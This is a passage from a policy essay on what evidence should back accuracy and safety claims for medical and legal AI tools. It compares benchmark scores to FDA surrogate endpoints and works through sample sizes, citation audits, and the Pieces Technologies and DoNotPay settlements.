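A court could take a random sample of its filings every quarter and use software to check every citation in them, whether or not a judge had complained. Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project that check citations against court records. The sample would include fabrications that judges miss, so the formula would no longer need *d*.

The court would also need to know which filings involved AI, and detectors are too unreliable to identify them. Demir reports that Texas has proposed requiring people who sign a filing to vouch that its citations aren't fabricated. In the same statement, signers could name the AI tool and its version, and report whether someone had opened each source. Some would lie or forget, probably including many of the careless ones. Companies that sell legal AI could supply some of the missing information, because they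 can record which model wrote a draft. Comparing drafts with the filed versions would show how many fabrications the model produced and how many the lawyers removed.

Researchers would need about 5,800 AI-assisted filings from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8 incidents per 1,000 such filings to 4. If a third of all filings involve AI, they would have to collect about 17,500 filings per period. Software could check whether the cases cited in all those filings exist, but lawyers would have to read a smaller sample to see whether the cases support the arguments.

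### Which legal outcomes a benchmark could stand in for

A benchmark gain plausibly indicates fewer fabricated citations in filings if the test uses similar documents and search tools. The benefit can shrink if people check less, but in the example the later model would make filings riskier only if people left more than 80% of its fabrications unchecked.

The link is weaker for real cases cited in support of the wrong point. Demir's test measures something close to this error, but plain accuracy and benchmarks of invented citations don't. Measuring missed authorities requires a test that counts what the tool failed to find. Lexis+ AI reported far fewer irrelevant provisions than Westlaw's tool but missed most of the law, so a benchmark that counted only false statements would have favoured it.

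No one has shown that scores on any published benchmark are linked to bad advice or to clients' results. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that people without lawyers describe their problems in everyday terms and often start from a mistaken idea of the law, which a model may accept and build on. AI Directory reports that Shah and Levy found no clear sign that AI-assisted federal complaints were of lower quality. This is mildly reassuring, but a well-written complaint can still make a claim that the person should never have brought.

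## What evidence should come before a safety claim

No published factuality benchmark has a demonstrated link to how patients or clients fare. A developer that calls its model safe for a clinic or law firm because of a benchmark score is therefore relying on an unvalidated surrogate for those outcomes. Drug companies sometimes rely on unvalidated surrogates too, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limits when they can do so and requires a follow-up trial.

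### How the FDA treats unproven surrogates

FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* describes three levels of surrogate:

- A candidate surrogate is one whose ability to predict benefit researchers are still evaluating.
- A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale, but too little clinical data to count as validated.
- A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit.

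A validated surrogate such as blood pressure can support ordinary approval. A surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit can support only accelerated approval, which is for serious or life-threatening conditions and takes into account whether patients have other treatments. By these definitions, most factuality benchmarks are candidate surrogates.

A company that gets accelerated approval must still run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit. Congress strengthened this duty in late 2022, after several controversial approvals. The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) says the agency generally intends to require that the trial be underway before approval. A trial is underway if it has started enrolling patients, has a reasonable completion date and is progressing well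 enough to meet that date. The company must report progress about every 180 days, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently.

The FDA's record with accelerated approval is mixed. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that the agency granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Half became full approvals, in a median of 3.2 years. In 2022, federal inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were behind schedule. The FDA now wants labels to describe the uncertainty about a drug's benefit.

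The best-known failure of a surrogate measure involved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021 because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain. According to Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. The drug later left the market. Older surrogates can be weak too. *Proxy Praxis* cites a review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. Of these, 22 had no published meta-analysis linking them to patients' outcomes, and only 3 of the other 15 showed consistently strong links.

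The FDA may be growing stricter. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that a new draft describes clinical endpoints as "preferred when feasible" and surrogate endpoints as an alternative.

Acting on an unproven surrogate is usually harder to justify for a model update than for a drug. A patient with a fatal disease and no other treatment may reasonably try a drug that has only been shown to shrink tumours. A hospital considering an update can keep using the old version, so by waiting it misses only whatever improvement the update would bring.

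### What a trial report must admit

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* modifies nine items of the standard checklist for trial reports and adds two. Most of these items would suit a model's release post equally well.

| What the trial report should state | Equivalent in a model's release post |
|---|---|
| That the main outcome is a surrogate, and what it stands in for | "This score stands in for clinicians' decisions" |
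| Why the researchers used a surrogate | How long a study of decisions would take |
| Evidence, or lack of it, that the surrogate is valid for this treatment and population | Results from earlier updates of the same product, with similar users |
| Whether the sample size was chosen to show an effect big enough to predict benefit | Whether the test has enough questions to confirm a gain above the threshold |
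| Whether the trial could adequately capture harms | How common a severe error could be without appearing in the test |
| Plans to check the real outcome | The design and date of the outcome study |
| Whether participants knew that the trial measured a surrogate | Whether hospitals and patients know |

A search found no published trial that handled the last item well, so the guideline adapts a passage from a trial protocol. Honest answers to the third item can also be uncomfortable. The guideline cites a review of cancer trials in which the correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and on survival was low (0.7 or less) for 52% of surrogates and high (0.85 or more) for only 23%.

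Researchers can satisfy the checklist by being open about their methods, without changing anything. A developer could satisfy it by writing that no evidence links its benchmark to outcomes, and a hospital would still learn more from that than from most release posts.

### Current rules for medical and legal AI

In the US, much of the software that advises clinicians needs no evidence of accuracy before it goes on sale. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains that such software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

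1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA cites automation bias in explaining the fourth criterion, and says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet that criterion. It recommends but does not require that developers describe the clinical studies that validated their software. Software that advises patients counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products.

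The FDA loosened its rules in January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that software can now give a single recommendation without facing enforcement if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on January 7.

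Generative AI may face stricter requirements. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarizes a discussion paper that the FDA published in August. Under the approach in that paper, developers would first test a device on benchmarks and then confirm the results clinically, for example through a silent deployment or a prospective study, because benchmarks may miss problems with users, workflow or patients. Raman and colleagues propose a similar staged evaluation. The FDA paper does not specify the necessary sample sizes.

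Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the agency as considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release, which would be a kind of accelerated approval for software. Lenz points out that FDA device guidance has allowed this trade-off before, but the agency has been reluctant to make it in practice. The idea is not yet policy. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that it does not set out expectations about evidence, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA paper drew more than 500 comments.

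The EU has stricter rules but has postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. The law firm CMS gives August 2, 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but it sets no minimum score. Its high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not ordinary research tools for lawyers.

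The main safeguard in law is that lawyers are responsible for what they sign. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, this includes the legal claims in their filings, whatever software they used. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, says that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a smaller set of contracts and found its summaries accurate doesn't necessarily have to review every contract by hand.

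This is sensible advice, but the opinion doesn't say how large the test should be. A lawyer who finds no mistakes in 30 summaries can't rule out that almost 10% of all such summaries contain a mistake.

### Two companies that claimed too much

Consumer-protection law also covers claims about accuracy, and US authorities have already used it. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells hospitals software for summarizing patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but for five years it must define any such metric it advertises and explain how it calculated it.

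DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check its output. In a settlement announced in September 2024 and finalized early the next year, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

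Neither authority had to prove that a patient or client was harmed. A company can therefore break the law just by claiming more than its evidence supports. However, the cases don't establish how much evidence would have been enough.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

The scheme below is a new proposal, and no regulator or professional body has adopted it. It bases the wording of a claim on the kind of study that supports it.

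| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Scores higher on benchmark X" | The score, its margin of error and the abstention rate |
| "Makes fewer errors on work like yours" | Experts grade answers to real queries without knowing which version wrote them |
| "Helps users decide better" | A randomized comparison of users |
| "Safe for this use" | Data on outcomes, or a validated surrogate, plus monitoring after release |

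Every claim should also name the version tested, because evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

Google could make the first kind of claim for Gemini 4 Carbon now. Carbon's accuracy on AA-Omniscience is 10 points higher than Argon's, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. Google would also have to report that Carbon abstains or gives only a partial answer on about 37% of questions, compared with 50% for Argon, ideally with separate figures for abstentions and partial answers. A buyer could then work out that Carbon also gives more wrong answers.

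The second claim requires real queries from the kind of work the buyer does. Suppose an old version makes errors in 10% of its answers and a new one in 7%. If the two versions answer different queries, experts need to grade about 1,360 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Testing both versions on the same queries takes much less work than testing each on different ones. Suppose both versions are wrong on 5% of queries, only the old one is wrong on another 5%, and only the new one is wrong on another 2%. About 610 queries, or 1,220 answers, are then enough to detect the improvement. The experts should count severe errors separately.

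### How many cases support "1 in 100,000"

Some companies would rather claim that severe errors almost never happen. If experts find none in *n* cases, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

No severe errors in 3,000 cases therefore means a rate of at most about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none. The claim that Pieces made, 1 in 100,000, needs about 300,000 cases without a severe error. If there are any, it needs more:

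| Severe errors found | Cases needed to support a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |

Even a product that meets the claimed error rate could fail the test. If its true rate were 1 severe error in a million cases, a tenth of the claimed rate, it would still have a 26% chance of making at least one in 300,000 cases.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers catch every severe error. If they catch only 70%, finding none in 300,000 summaries supports only the claim that the rate is at most 1 in 70,000. An automated grader could check that many summaries cheaply, but someone would first have to measure how many severe errors it misses.

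Clustered errors weaken the evidence further. Suppose a law firm checks 3,000 citations from 150 briefs and finds none invented. If a model that invents one citation tends to invent several in the same brief, the firm effectively has a sample of 150, and up to 2% of its briefs could still contain invented citations.

### Showing better decisions and outcomes

To support a claim that a system helps users make better decisions, a study must randomly assign users to the new system or to what they would otherwise use. Detecting a rise in right decisions from 85% to 88% takes about 2,000 decisions per group if the decisions are independent. If each clinician makes 50 decisions, and decisions by the same clinician have a correlation of 0.05, it takes about 7,000 decisions from 140 clinicians per group. Collecting 100 decisions from each clinician would only reduce the number of clinicians to about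 120 per group, so recruiting more clinicians helps more than following the same ones for longer.

Bad outcomes are usually rarer than wrong decisions, so a study needs more patients to detect a change in them. Detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.6% takes about 17,000 patients per group before allowing for clustering. The allowance used in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult would raise that to about 26,000.

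Safety often means that a new version is no worse than the old one, but finding no significant difference doesn't prove this. Researchers must rule out an increase in failures larger than an agreed limit. If the failure rate is 2.0% with both versions, ruling out an increase of 0.4 percentage points takes about 19,000 patients per group, before adjusting for clustering. A safety claim should therefore state the largest increase in harm that the data can't exclude.

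No trial of this size will detect very rare harms, so monitoring has to continue after release. Suppose a severe harm normally follows 1 in 10,000 visits. A hospital network with 100,000 visits a month would expect 10 cases and could investigate any month with 16 or more. This would cause a false alarm in about 5% of months, and would detect a doubling of the rate within one month 84% of the time. A clinic with 1,000 visits a month would expect about one case a year, so it could learn almost nothing on its own and would need to pool reports with other small clinics.

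### When a benchmark gain alone could justify an update

A hospital or law firm could approve an update on its score alone if all five of these conditions held:

1. **A measured relationship.** Past updates in a class defined beforehand, such as new models in the same product, show how well score gains predict outcome gains.
2. **A large enough gain.** The score gain exceeds the surrogate threshold effect for the chosen risk, and errors on the most dangerous questions have not increased.
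3. **The same users and checking.** The people who use the system, and the care with which they check it, are the same as when researchers measured the relationship. A hospital can test this by planting known errors in training cases and counting how many its clinicians catch.
4. **Random audits.** The organization still runs outcome studies on a random sample of the updates it approves, since Schultzberg showed that the rule could otherwise stop working without anyone noticing.
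5. **An expiry date.** The approval rule lapses after a fixed period, such as a year, unless new outcome data support it. It should lapse sooner if the surrounding care changes.

The third condition is likely to cause the most trouble. The bar association's opinion allows a lawyer to check a tool's work less if the tool has done well in a test. That may be reasonable for the version the lawyer tested, but once lawyers check less, the earlier relationship between scores and false citations no longer applies.

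No organization in medicine or law is known to meet the first condition, so for now every update in those fields needs other support. Weir and Taylor recommend more use of conditional approvals for drugs with promising surrogate results, followed by trials of the outcomes that matter to patients. A hospital could likewise adopt updates provisionally. It would randomly assign half its clinicians to the new version, tell them the benefit is unconfirmed, and return to the old version on a fixed date unless the results supported the change.

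The study should start when the new version is released. The FDA warns that patients can be hard to enrol in a trial once they can get the drug without joining it. Similarly, a hospital that gives the new version to everyone has no comparison group left.

A provisional approval should also end automatically. Accelerated approval lasts until the FDA withdraws it, and *Proxy Praxis* reports that cancer drugs typically stay on the market even after follow-up studies fail to show that they extend survival.

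### Applying the scheme to AI Consult and Vincent AI

AI Consult has better evidence behind it than almost any other medical product that uses a language model. Penda Health could truthfully claim that the GPT-4o version helped its clinicians make better decisions, provided it added that physicians judged those decisions from the notes alone.

The randomized trial also supports a narrow claim about safety. At the upper end of its 95% interval, the odds of treatment failure were 8% higher with the tool, which from a base of 2.0% means between one and two extra failures per 1,000 patients. Penda could say that a larger increase is unlikely in clinics like its own. But it could not call the tool safe without qualification, and it would need to keep monitoring for rarer harms.

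If Penda replaced GPT-4o with GPT-6 Astra, it would need new evidence for most of these claims. It could publish benchmark scores the same day, and within weeks it could run both models on several hundred logged records and have physicians grade the answers. But to claim that the new model improved decisions further, it would have to randomly assign clinicians to one model or the other.

In the US, the FDA might count one function of a product as a medical device but not another. Advice on a routine prescription could meet all four criteria for not being a device. An alert that an infant needs oxygen would probably count as one because it concerns an urgent decision.

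The legal research tool Vincent AI was also tested in a randomized trial, but on law students. The evidence supports the claim that it improved students' work on four of six assignments, but does not yet support the same claim about practising lawyers. It also does not support the advertisement by the tool's maker, vLex, that it hallucinates less than humans. If 2% of unaided assignments contained a false statement, showing that the tool halved this rate would take about 2,300 assignments per group, roughly nine times as many as the trial had.

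For court filings, a law firm could check the tool's work directly instead of relying on a surrogate measure. It could take a random sample of the briefs it has filed with the tool's help, check every citation, and have lawyers read the cited passages. The result would support a claim about false citations in that firm's filings. For advice on leases or wills, vLex could support the first two claims fairly soon and the third with a trial among practising lawyers, but it would need data on outcomes to support the fourth.

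### Cost, delay and large firms

The most obvious objection is that all this grading is expensive. The table assumes that an expert needs five minutes per item.

| Claim | Items to grade | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fall from 10% to 7%, same queries for both versions | 1,220 | 100 hours |
| Severe errors below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| Right decisions rise from 85% to 88% | 14,000 | 1,200 hours |
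| Severe errors below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |

Any company that sells to hospitals could easily manage the first two. The last would take a dozen or more experts a year. A company that can't afford that can instead claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, which is less impressive but which it could defend in court.

A stronger objection is that delay leads to deaths. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs through accelerated approval had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each. Acting on an unproven surrogate can be worth the risk.

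The scheme allows for this by restricting what a company can claim while leaving hospitals free to use the product. A hospital that wants the newest model could adopt it provisionally and help produce the missing evidence. Cautious hospitals may still wait for a safety claim before buying. In a rich country with enough doctors, that delay would probably do little harm for most updates. It could do much more where the alternative to a chatbot is no advice at all, and a clinic there might reasonably accept weaker evidence as long as it monitors the results.

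The third objection is that only large firms could afford the evidence for the stronger claims. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access and discourage investment. A trial with 280 clinicians costs a company about the same whether it has ten customers or a thousand, so the expense falls hardest on new companies.

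Sharing the work of validating surrogates would help. *Proxy Praxis* describes validated surrogates as public goods, because every company can use them once one has paid for the research, so each has little reason to pay. Validation can be slow even when the trial data already exist. The effort to qualify bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials began in 2013 and succeeded only in December 2025.

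Hospital networks, insurers or governments could instead fund studies that pair AI systems' scores with outcomes, and publish the data for any developer to use. A small company would still have to show that its product is the kind of change those studies covered.

The provisional route would also help small companies. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that accelerated approval lets small biotech firms start earning revenue sooner. A startup could likewise sell its product with a modest claim, then use the income and its first customers' data to support a stronger one. Some startups would put off the promised study, as drug companies have done, so the right to keep making the claim should expire on a fixed date.
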